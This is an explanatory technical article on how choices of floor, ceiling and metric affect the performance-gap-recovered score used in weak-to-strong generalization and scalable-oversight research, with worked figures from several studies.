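# Floor, ceiling and normalization choices in performance-gap-recovered scores for AI alignment

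## What a gap-recovered score measures and where it came from

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for methods that train or supervise a capable AI model with help from something less capable, such as a smaller model or a person without expertise in the task. It is the fraction of the gap between a weak performance and a strong one that the method closes. A PGR of 0 means the method only matched the weak performance, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the strong one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the score to compare experiments on models of very different sizes.

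The score comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Developers steer models largely by asking people to rate outputs and then training the models towards the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, so that a rater could not tell whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run. To study remedies in advance, researchers build small versions of the problem in which correct answers exist but the supervisor does not have them.

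A plain test score is a poor way to compare such remedies, because it also depends on how capable the model is. Suppose one group tests its method on a small model, which answers 70% of the questions correctly, and a second group tests another method on a larger model, which gets 85%. The larger model might have reached 85% with the first method too, or with a method that does nothing. Subtracting a starting score helps only partly, because a gain of 5 points is weak if 30 were possible but close to the best possible result if only 6 were. PGR divides the gain by the gain that was possible, which is meant to isolate the method's contribution.

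### Sandwiching

The idea of testing oversight between two reference levels is older than the ratio. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed that alignment researchers practise on models that were already better than some people at a "fuzzy" task, meaning one without a simple automatic signal of success. Its opening example was health advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The model had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would. Cotra wanted methods for getting the best advice the model could give. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show an ability it already has.

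In her method, which she called sandwiching, researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than another, then work out how to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In her coding example, researchers use demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers to fine-tune a model (train it further) to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. They then try to match that performance with a process that people who cannot code could carry out. In her translation example, the more capable group is fluent in both English and French, while the less capable group knows only one of the languages and has at most a dictionary for the other. The less capable group may get help, for instance from models that explain technical terms. In a comment under the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's stricter condition, that no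 data from the experts should enter the training process, and added that she should have stressed it more.

Cotra's coding example contains the parts of a formula, although she did not propose one. The parts are what the non-coders can do unaided, what they achieve with help, and what the experts' feedback achieves. She also held that making the model larger does not count as a result, because the aim was to realise the potential of existing models. PGR is an attempt to express that rule as a number.

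### Weak models in place of people

Sandwiching needs two groups of people, and studies with people are slow. Burns and colleagues use a setup that they note resembles sandwiching, but with models in place of the people. They do three training runs for any task that has a dataset and a way of scoring answers.

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, the labels that count as correct. This model is the weak supervisor, and its test performance is the floor (W). It then labels a fresh set of examples, making mistakes as it goes.
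2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels. This model is the student, and its test performance is S.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its test performance is the ceiling (C).

S can exceed W even though training rewards the student for copying the supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues reason that a large pretrained model already represents much of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to elicit the right ability, not instill it. On this view, the ceiling represents "everything the strong model knows" about the task, and the ratio measures how much of that the weak labels elicited.

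The third run uses correct labels, which a human overseer of a superhuman model would lack. Burns and colleagues use them for measurement and acknowledge that there will be none for tasks humans can't evaluate. PGR can therefore be computed only in experiments where correct labels are available.

The setup works with any pair of models and any labeled task, so it is easy to repeat. This flexibility also makes some kind of normalization hard to avoid. The models in the original study spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so raw accuracies would mostly have reflected model size.

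### The ratio and how to read it

The formula is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

and its denominator, ceiling minus floor, is the gap (D). Take a weak supervisor that scores 60%, a student that scores 70% and a ceiling of 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 available points, so its PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. Some authors write this as 50%.

A PGR of 0 means that the student scores the same as its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of 0. A student that makes different mistakes, but just as many, also gets 0, so the score alone is not evidence that the student is imitating its supervisor.

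A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as the copy trained on correct labels, whose accuracy is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 1 still gets one answer in five wrong.

Scores sometimes fall outside this range. A score below 0 means the student did worse than its supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to supervise Qwen-14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the floor was 64.91% and the ceiling was 89.91%. With one training method, the student scored 62.22%, for a PGR of −10.76%.

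A score above 1 means the student beat the model that had the correct labels, either by luck or because the ceiling run fell short of what the strong model could do. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a mild case of 106.9%, as well as scores of 1537.5% and −1315.4%. They warn that the ratio can take extreme values when the gap is small. The student that scored −1315.4% was only 3.42 points worse than its supervisor, so the gap was about a quarter of a point.

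These readings hold only if the ceiling is above the floor. If the strong model trained on ground truth scores below the weak supervisor, the denominator is negative, and a worse student gets a higher score.

### Two properties of the ratio

Multiply every score by one constant, add another constant to each, and the PGR stays where it was. This operation is an affine change of scale. With aS + b in place of S, and likewise for W and C, where a is not zero:

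((aS + b) − (aW + b)) / ((aC + b) − (aW + b)) = a(S − W) / a(C − W) = (S − W) / (C − W)

The added constant b drops out of each difference, and a cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the scores can be fractions or percentages. The constant a can also be negative, so error rates work as well as accuracies. In error rates, the example above becomes 40, 30 and 20, and (30 − 40)/(20 − 40) is again 0.5. The theoretical papers *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) both define PGR through risk, a measure of expected error for which lower is better. They subtract the student's risk from the supervisor's in the numerator and the ceiling's risk from the supervisor's in the denominator, and the two sign changes cancel.

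PGR is guaranteed to stay the same only under affine changes to the metric, which replace every score x with ax + b for fixed a and b. EleutherAI computes PGR from the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. No affine change converts accuracy into ROC area, so the same three models can have different PGRs under the two metrics.

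The second property is that, for one pair of models and one task, PGR ranks methods in the same order as raw accuracy, as long as the gap is positive. W and C are fixed and only S varies from method to method, so PGR is a straight-line function of S with slope 1/D. In Lang and colleagues' experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions, the floor was 64.70% and the ceiling was 93.40% with GPT-2 as supervisor. Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels brought the student to 77.90%, a PGR of 45.99%, and their own method brought it to 83.30%, a PGR of 64.81%. Each extra point of accuracy adds about 3.5 points of PGR here, so raw accuracy is enough to show which method did best on SciQ with this pair.

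Normalization begins to matter when the pair or the task changes. Lang and colleagues also ran their experiments with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, and the same 14-billion-parameter student. These are their results for plain fine-tuning, in per cent, with the raw gain worked out from them:

| Task | Weak supervisor | Floor (W) | Student (S) | Ceiling (C) | Raw gain (S − W) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
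| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.70 | 77.90 | 93.40 | 13.20 | 46.0 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.80 | 88.10 | 93.40 | 4.30 | 44.8 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.91 | 65.89 | 89.91 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.92 | 80.85 | 89.91 | 1.93 | 17.6 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.17 | 71.99 | 89.72 | 4.82 | 21.4 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.13 | 81.37 | 89.72 | 2.24 | 21.2 |

On SciQ, the student with the better supervisor is ten points more accurate but has a slightly lower PGR. With plain fine-tuning, the student trained on GPT-2's labels gained 13.20 points over a floor of 64.70, about three times the 4.30 points that the student trained on Qwen-1.8B's labels gained over a floor of 83.80. Their PGRs are still about equal, because each student closed about the same share of its gap. Treating the two results as equally successful assumes that the 4.30 points were about as hard to gain as the 13.20. That may be true,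 but it is a claim about the models and tests that dividing by D does not establish, and every comparison of PGRs across models or tasks depends on an assumption of this kind.

### The first results and present use

Burns and colleagues made such comparisons from the start. On 22 language classification datasets, with GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when they added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where these contradict the weak labels. Results were much worse for reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Plain fine-tuning on this task usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. They concluded that weak-to-strong generalization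 is particularly poor for reward modeling, and that training on human ratings may scale badly to superhuman models.

Those figures date from 2023, and the one for reward modeling has not held generally. Le and colleagues trained reward models on six public preference datasets, using a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student from Meta's Llama family. Plain fine-tuning gave PGRs between 32.2% and 146.1%. The gaps behind these percentages were only about 2 to 5 points of accuracy, so they are weak evidence that reward modeling has become easy. With a pair of Qwen models, the same method on the same datasets gave PGRs from −89.1% to about 1,000%.

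The score is still standard. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls it "a commonly adopted criterion". Le and colleagues report it so that their results can be compared with earlier work, and they also report raw gains. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a second ratio, which compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels available. If that model does better, training on weak labels was wasted effort, even if the PGR is high.

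Researchers have also used automated search to raise PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, invent training methods, and a server returned a PGR for each attempt. They chose a pair of small Qwen models partly because the gap between them was substantial. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding with the same two models. Wen and colleagues then tested another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. That method had scored 0.78 on the small pair, but it added half a point on Sonnet 4's held-out evaluation,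 which was within the noise.

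## Choosing the floor

The formula for PGR works with any floor below the ceiling. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's performance, and later studies usually do the same. But the floor could also be the strong model's score before it sees any weak labels, its score after training on the few correct labels a developer might have, or chance. (In experiments with human judges, the unaided judge often plays this part.)

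These floors answer different questions. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions the weak supervisor gets 60% right and the ceiling is 85%. The strong model's zero-shot performance, its score when only prompted, is 72%, and a small set of correct labels would bring it to 78%. Here are the scores of two students, one with an accuracy of 75% and one with 70%:

| Floor | Question it answers | PGR at S = 75 | PGR at S = 70 |
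|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (50) | Did the student learn anything about the task? | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Weak supervisor (60) | Did the student beat its teacher? | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Strong model, zero-shot (72) | Did the weak labels add anything? | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Strong model, few correct labels (78) | Was weak supervision worth using? | −0.43 | −1.14 |

The student that scored 70% beat its teacher by ten points, so by the usual definition the method recovered 40% of the gap. But the strong model would have scored 72% without any training on the weak labels.

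### How far the score moves

The effect of the floor is easiest to see in the share of the gap that the student did not recover:

1 − PGR = (C − S) / (C − W)

W appears only in the denominator. Differentiating with respect to W, with S and C fixed, gives

dPGR/dW = −(C − S) / (C − W)² = −(1 − PGR) / D

so each point added to the floor lowers the score by about (1 − PGR)/D. (The score is sensitive to the ceiling too, but by a different amount.) In the example, D is 25 points from the weak floor. The student at 75% loses 0.40/25 = 0.016 per point, and the student at 70% loses 0.60/25 = 0.024.

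This slope is accurate only for small changes in the floor. If the floor rises from 60 to 72, the slope predicts a fall of 0.19 in the better student's recovered share, but the actual fall is 0.37, because the slope steepens as the gap shrinks from 25 points to 13. For a change this large, it is safer to recompute the unrecovered share, which rises from 10/25 = 0.40 to 10/13 = 0.77.

Raising the floor lowers a student's score most when the student is far below the ceiling. A student exactly at the ceiling scores 1 with any floor, and a student above the ceiling gains when the floor rises. For one pair of models on one task, changing the floor moves the zero point and rescales the differences between methods, but the methods stay in order of accuracy. The two students' scores, for example, differ by 0.20 with the weak floor and by 0.38 with the zero-shot floor. When scores are compared across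 model pairs or tasks, changing the floor can reverse the order.

### The strong model without the weak labels

The weak floor fits the experiments' motivating question of whether a model can become better than the people who supervise it. However, it does not separate what the weak labels contributed from what the strong model could already do. The natural comparison for that is the same strong model, prompted without weak labels.

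Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles to compare students trained by weaker supervisors with zero-shot models of the same size. Each model read the moves that led to a position and had to name the best next move. The pretraining data had included games between players with Elo chess ratings of 1800 or higher, so the models could already play to some extent, and zero-shot accuracy rose with model size. Students of much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the zero-shot accuracy of a model of their own size.

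The PGRs for these students use the weak supervisor's accuracy as the floor, so they don't show that some weak labels lowered accuracy below the student's zero-shot level. With the smallest supervisors, the chess PGRs were close to zero, which makes the weak labels look ineffective rather than harmful.

Even fine-tuning on correct labels may not beat zero-shot on every part of a test. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. These models generally beat the zero-shot score on the overall test set, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse.

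Burns and colleagues themselves raised the objection that PGRs on the language tasks might be high because the knowledge was easy to elicit. On seven of the tasks, they compared fine-tuning on correct labels with zero-shot prompts and with five-shot prompts, which contain five solved examples. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models. At that size, five-shot prompting became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so a student has to do very well to beat a prompt.

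If the answers in a few-shot prompt are correct, the floor includes a little ground truth. If the weak supervisor wrote them, the comparison tests whether training on weak labels beats showing the model a few of them. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with weak labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels was clearly better for small students. For the largest students, the prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than the prompt.

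A prompted floor measured on familiar language tasks may be too demanding a standard for students. Many of these tasks probably occurred in the pretraining data in some form, and Burns and colleagues conjecture that this helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If a superhuman model's knowledge never appeared in text that way, a prompt might draw out much less of it.

Some models have no zero-shot score. DINO models, for example, learn from images without labels, so they can't name what is in a picture until someone trains a classifier on top of them. Burns and colleagues trained such classifiers on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier. The resulting classifiers still beat AlexNet's 56.6% accuracy, with PGRs of 57.8% and 41.5% for two DINO models.

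### When the prompted floor is low

The zero-shot floor can also be the easier one to beat. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used Meta's Llama2-70b as the student on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. With zero-shot prompting, the model solved 12.36% of the GSM8K test problems, or 18.35% when told to think step by step. On MATH, the corresponding figures were 6.40% and 7.20%. Yang and colleagues left these results out of their main comparison because few-shot prompting did much better.

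All three of their weak supervisors had trained on correct solutions and beat the student's zero-shot score on GSM8K. The best, Mistral-7b, reached 59.51%. The reported accuracies and PGRs imply a ceiling of about 71.95%, so a student that only matched Mistral-7b would get a PGR of 0.77 with the zero-shot floor but 0 with the weak floor, which is much stricter here.

Using few-shot prompting as the floor changes the score again. Yang and colleagues prompted Llama2-70b with four solutions written by their weakest GSM8K supervisor, Google's Gemma-2b, without checking that they were right. Llama2-70b then solved 56.48% of the problems. When fine-tuned on all of Gemma-2b's roughly 7,000 solutions, it solved only 29.04%. The fine-tuned student has a PGR of 0.08 with the weak floor, 0.20 with the zero-shot floor and −1.77 with the few-shot floor.

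Their own method did better. It fine-tunes the strong model only on problems where the weak model and the few-shot-prompted strong model reach the same final answer. The best student supervised by Gemma-2b reached 60.12%, which is a PGR of 0.75 measured from the weak floor but 0.24 from the few-shot floor.

The few-shot floor also depends on which examples go into the prompt. Four more carefully chosen examples raised the prompted score from 56.48% to 64.06%, above the earlier student's 60.12%. Yang and colleagues then used the better prompt to produce new training data, and the resulting student reached 64.75%. Its PGR is 0.85 from the weak floor, higher than the earlier student's, but 0.09 from the new few-shot floor. It beat the prompt by 0.69 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

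Those results are for a 2023 model. In preliminary tests with its successor, Llama3-70b, Yang and colleagues found that few-shot prompting already brought out most of the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that further training helped little or lowered performance. A few-shot floor on those datasets would leave almost nothing to recover.

On OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, the order of the two floors reversed again. Llama3-70b solved 8.63% with four examples written by its weak supervisor, Llama3-8b-instruct, while the supervisor solved 11.82% on its own with no examples. We have no rule for predicting which floor will be higher. A claim that weak training produced something new should therefore require the trained model to score above the higher floor, which readers can check only if the study reports both.

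### Supervisors of different quality

Another drawback of the weak floor is that it moves whenever the supervisor changes. Yang and colleagues calculated PGRs for their three supervisors, decided that the differences between them gave no meaningful insight, and reported test accuracy in the main text instead. They do not explain further, but their GSM8K results for plain fine-tuning suggest a reason. The last column is calculated from their zero-shot result with the step-by-step prompt, and all figures are percentages.

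| Weak supervisor | Floor (W) | Student (S) | PGR from weak floor | PGR from zero-shot floor (18.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 8.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 22.5 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 14.6 | 80.2 |

A better supervisor always gave a better student, but the PGR from the weak floor goes up and then down. Replacing Llama2-7b with Mistral-7b raised the student by 18.95 points and the floor by 25.70, so the score fell. Yang and colleagues' own method shows the same thing more starkly. Its best student, at 68.39%, learned from Mistral-7b and has the lowest PGR of the three, 71.4%. The students of Llama2-7b and Gemma-2b reached 63.76% and 60.12%, with PGRs of 78.5% and 74.7%. (Yang and colleagues print 75.71% for Gemma-2b, but their accuracies give the lower figure.)

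A further problem is that a small change in how well the supervisor trains could reorder the scores in the column. By the sensitivity formula, a one-point change in the floor changes PGR by about 2 points with Gemma-2b as supervisor, and by nearly 7 points with Mistral-7b, where the gap is only about 12 points.

With the zero-shot floor, the students are again ranked by accuracy, because they all share the same floor and ceiling. Yang and colleagues lost little by reporting accuracy for the same reason. They had one student model and one ceiling per dataset, so the ratio could only have normalized for the supervisor. However, the last column should not be credited to the method, since most of the 80.2% for Mistral-7b reflects how good the model already was.

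### A few correct labels

A developer who has some correct labels faces a more practical choice. One option is to train a weak model on them, let it label a larger set of examples, and train the strong model on those labels. The other is to skip the weak model and train the strong model on the correct labels directly. The second ratio in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the outperforming ratio (OPR), compares the two:

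OPR = (risk of the strong model trained on the few correct labels) / (risk of the student)

Risk here is the average squared distance between a model's prediction and the true value, so an OPR above 1 means the student predicts better than the directly trained model. If OPR is below 1, direct training gives a better model with less computation. PGR can't show this because its formula doesn't include the directly trained model.

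The paper's theory shows how much the two scores can differ. It treats fine-tuning as regression on a limited number of features, and the result depends on how much the two models' features overlap. The student reproduces the supervisor's errors in the features they share and averages out most of them in the rest. In the paper's simulations, the weak model has 200 feature dimensions and the strong model has 100, with an overlap of up to 90.

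With 401 correct labels and 10,000 weak labels, its formulas give the weak supervisor a risk of 1.00, the directly trained strong model 0.33 and the ceiling 0.01. These risks are in units of the label noise and leave out the small errors that remain even with unlimited data. With an overlap of 10, the student's risk is 0.06, so PGR is 0.95 and OPR is 5.6. With an overlap of 90, the student's risk is 0.46. PGR is still 0.55, which looks like a decent result, but OPR is 0.73, so the developer should have trained on the correct labels.

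The simulations are consistent with this. At an overlap of 90, the student beat its teacher but not the directly trained model. At an overlap of 10, it beat both when there were a moderate number of correct labels and enough weak ones, but the directly trained model eventually overtook it as the number of correct labels grew. An OPR therefore means little unless the number of labels is also reported.

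The directly trained model can also serve as the floor in the PGR formula. The sign of the score then leads to the same conclusion as OPR (the score is about −0.4 in the case with an overlap of 90), but PGR still requires a ceiling run, which OPR does not. A disadvantage of OPR is that, unlike PGR, it changes when a constant is added to both risks.

Whether this floor is fair depends on what the weak supervisor represents. In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, the supervisor learned from the correct labels for half of each dataset. A strong model trained on that half would probably come close to the ceiling and beat nearly every student. That would be a good reason not to use weak supervision on those tasks, but it would be much less relevant to the problem the experiments imitate, where there are no correct labels to train on.

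### Chance

Chance is usually the easiest floor to beat. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their language tasks so that guessing scores exactly 50%. If the answers were unbalanced, a model could beat a coin flip by always giving the more common answer, so the floor would have to be higher.

If PGR uses chance as its floor, the student gets credit for everything its supervisor already knew. A student that copied the 60% supervisor in the example would score 0.29. The image experiment has 1,000 categories, so chance is 0.1%, and AlexNet's own accuracy would count as 89% recovery with the weaker of the two DINO models. Chance is more useful for checking whether there is any skill to measure.

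The long-standing human-normalized score for agents playing Atari games sets random play at 0 and human play at 1, which is the PGR formula with chance as the floor. Researchers rarely report chance scores alongside the generalization gap, which is an agent's score on the levels it trained on minus its score on new ones. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) added a chance floor for eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates its levels automatically, by running a player that picks actions at random.

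In the game Heist, the trained agents scored 2.88 on new levels and the random player scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not improve their score on new levels. The higher training score widened the generalization gap, even though the agents had no measurable skill on new levels to begin with.

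Keshari also found that an agent can score above or below the floor depending on how it picks its actions. In Miner, random play scored 1.17 on new levels. The trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari therefore measures the floor on the same levels and with the same evaluation code as the agents, instead of using a published constant. ProcGen's standard scale uses published constants, and its zero point comes from agents trained without seeing the screen. Random play scores below that zero in most of the eight games.

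## Choosing the ceiling

The ceiling comes from a particular training run, so it depends on how many labels the researchers had, how they trained the model, when they stopped training and what they tested the model on. Burns and colleagues, though, treat it as a measure of everything the strong model knows about the task.

A ceiling set by fine-tuning on correct labels can be too low or too high. It is too low if training fails to bring out some of the model's ability, and every method then looks better than it is. Thousands of correct labels may also teach the model something new, which raises the ceiling above what the model already knew and makes methods look worse. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which happened. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning probably taught the largest models little, since few-shot prompts did nearly as well on many language tasks. Smaller models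 did poorly with prompts, which could mean either that they lacked the knowledge or that a prompt could not bring it out.

### How far the score moves

With S and W fixed, differentiating with respect to C gives

dPGR/dC = −(S − W) / (C − W)² = −PGR / D

so each point added to the ceiling lowers the score by about PGR/D. For the floor, the corresponding loss was (1 − PGR)/D. The floor therefore matters most for students that recovered little, and the ceiling for students that recovered a lot. Take the earlier example again, with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 85%. The student at 75% has a PGR of 0.60 and loses 0.60/25 = 0.024 per point of ceiling. The student at 70% has a PGR of 0.40 and loses 0.016.

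C appears only in the denominator, so moving the ceiling from C to C′ multiplies the PGR by exactly (C − W)/(C′ − W), however large the change. If the ceiling in the example rises from 85 to 90, both scores are multiplied by 25/30 and fall to 0.50 and 0.33. The better student still recovers 1.5 times as much as the other. Changing the ceiling never alters such ratios between methods, but it does alter the figure in a claim like "this method recovers 60% of the gap".

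A badly trained ceiling model raises every positive PGR measured against it. Researchers who want to show that a method works therefore have little incentive to tune the ceiling as carefully as the student.

### Training method and data

Burns and colleagues trained the same strong models on correct labels in more than one way. Averaged over some of the language tasks, full fine-tuning reached 82%, while linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal activations, reached 72%. Fine-tuning the models on weak labels and then training a probe on correct labels gave 78%.

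All three figures come from the same strong models with access to correct labels, so each could serve as a ceiling. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 65% and the student 70% (these two numbers are made up):

| Ceiling | Accuracy (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on correct labels | 72 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then probe on correct labels | 78 | 0.38 |
| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82 | 0.29 |

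If a probe's accuracy reflects what the model had already learned, and so serves as the ceiling, the method recovered most of the gap. With full fine-tuning as the ceiling, it recovered less than a third. The fine-tuned model scores ten points higher than the probe, so the probe clearly misses something, but some of those points could come from new learning. A reasonable rule is to train the ceiling the same way as the student. Burns and colleagues did this in their image experiment, where both students and ceilings were probes on frozen DINO models.

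PGR also depends on how much data the ceiling model is trained on. In the simulated regression problem from *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the better student had a PGR of 0.95. If the ceiling were the strong model trained on only 401 correct labels, the student's PGR would be (1.00 − 0.06)/(1.00 − 0.33) = 1.40.

More or harder examples do not always help, however. Burns and colleagues graded training examples by how large a model had to be to get them right consistently. They then trained models on correct labels up to various levels of difficulty, always with the same number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, but for the smaller models it then fell, usually once the examples were too hard for the model to fit. A small model trained on correct labels for all the examples can therefore score lower than the same model trained on an easier selection. They also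 mention datasets on which larger models did worse even with correct labels, though those models probably did not know less about the task.

The form of the correct labels can affect the ceiling more than any of the choices above. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compares two kinds of correct training data for GSM8K. A strong model solved 80.36% of the test problems when trained on worked solutions, but only 30.93% when trained on bare final answers. The second ceiling is far below the 74.8% that the weak supervisor reached when it reasoned step by step.

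### When training stops

A student that trains for too long on weak labels starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. In reward-modeling experiments by Burns and colleagues, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. To measure the effect, Burns and colleagues picked the training step at which the student did best on the correct labels, which typically raised PGR by about 5 points.

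On the language tasks, stopping training when the student did best on correct labels added 15 points compared with training to the end. It added 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which was the rule in the main language experiments. With the confidence loss, the benefit fell to about 5 points when the gap between the models was large.

Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to use correct labels to decide when to stop training, because a real overseer would have none. They also note that the best score along a noisy curve slightly overstates accuracy.

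Unlike the student run, the ceiling run has correct labels by definition, so researchers can use held-out ones to decide when to stop training. If they instead train the ceiling for a fixed time and use correct labels to choose the student's stopping point, the student's score is too high and the ceiling may be too low, and both errors raise PGR.

Le and colleagues also tested early stopping with their Llama models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. After three passes through the data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels left the student 1.71 points above its supervisor. When they used a validation score on the same dataset to decide when to stop, the student was 2.47 points above. The ceiling was 5.31 points above the supervisor, so early stopping raised PGR from 32% to 47%.

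### Giving the ceiling the same help

Some methods would improve any model, whatever labels it later trained on. Burns and colleagues tested one such method, which they call generative fine-tuning, for reward modeling. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred.

Generative fine-tuning improved students, but it also improved models trained on correct preference labels. Measured against the old ceiling, the student's PGR would have included both effects. Burns and colleagues therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra step, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. The weak supervisors did not get the step in this comparison, but PGR also improved in a second comparison where they did. Combined with early stopping based on correct labels, generative fine-tuning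 brought PGR on reward modeling to about 30–40%.

Some of the candidate answers may have come from people or stronger models, so their text could have helped the student even without the preference labels. The adjusted ceiling also guards against this, because both models had seen the same text.

With an adjusted ceiling, a student's PGR can fall even as its accuracy rises, because PGR ranks methods in the same order as accuracy only if they share a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 62%, the student 64% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.25. An extra training step raises the student to 65% and the ceiling to 76%. The student's PGR falls to 3/14 = 0.21 against the new ceiling, but would rise to 3/8 = 0.38 against the old one. Both scores are worth reporting, because the adjusted score measures how much of the better-prepared model's ability the weak labels brought out, while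 the unadjusted score measures how much of the original gap the whole recipe closed.

### The test domain

The ceiling models discussed so far were trained and tested on the same kind of data. In practice, supervision may cover only some of the kinds of conversation a model has to handle. Le and colleagues simulated this by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on another of the same broad type (helpfulness or harmlessness).

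There are then two possible ceilings. One is the strong model trained on correct labels from the source dataset, where the student also trained. The other is the strong model trained on correct labels from the target dataset, where the test takes place. Le and colleagues compared four methods with both. Two are plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss. In SEAM, the strong model writes out reasons to help the weak model choose labels. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those of the pretrained model. These are the average shortfalls outside the source domain, in points of accuracy:

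| Method | Below target-trained ceiling | Below source-trained ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 0.23 |

The two columns always differ by 5.22 points because the source-trained ceiling is that much lower than the target-trained one. ANCHOR is 0.92 points better than plain fine-tuning in both columns. That removes 80% of the shortfall from the source-trained ceiling but only 14% of the shortfall from the target-trained one.

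In individual cases, the choice of ceiling can decide whether a method appears to close the whole gap. With the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on the Anthropic Helpful dataset, the supervisor scored 52.96% and the ANCHOR student 61.15%. The student's PGR is 1.02 with the source-trained ceiling of 60.98%, but 0.42 with the target-trained ceiling of 72.64%. Training data mattered more than model size here, since the 1-billion-parameter supervisor reached 69.47% on the same test when trained on Anthropic Helpful, well above the 8-billion-parameter model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels.

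The source-trained ceiling can fall below the floor. With the Qwen models and the same two datasets, the supervisor scored 59.43% and the source-trained ceiling 58.40%. The ANCHOR student did worse than both, at 56.82%, but its PGR is −2.61/−1.03 = 2.53. The SEAM student did much better, at 67.63%, but its PGR is −7.96. With the target-trained ceiling of 71.31%, PGR ranks the students correctly, at −0.22 for ANCHOR and 0.69 for SEAM.

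The source-trained ceiling is better for isolating how much performance is lost to weak labels, provided it is above the floor. Someone deciding whether to rely on the reward model in a new domain needs the target-trained ceiling, because the whole shortfall affects the model's user, including the part caused by the change in domain.

The remaining shortfall of 0.23 points reflects more than the effect of weak labels. Le and colleagues compare all four methods with the same ceilings, so the ceiling model was not trained with a matching version of each method. If anchoring also improves transfer for models trained on correct labels, an anchored ceiling would be higher and the shortfall larger.

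### Scores above 1

If a student beats its ceiling by more than noise, its score is a better estimate of what the strong model can do than the ceiling is. With the Qwen models trained and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels reached 71.50%, for a PGR of 173%, and the ANCHOR student reached 73.80%. With 73.80% as the ceiling, the plain student's PGR is only 16% (0.45 of 2.75 points).

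If the ceiling were the strong model's best run, whatever labels it trained on, no score would exceed 1. But the best result of many runs is partly due to luck, and the ceiling would depend on how many methods the researchers tried.

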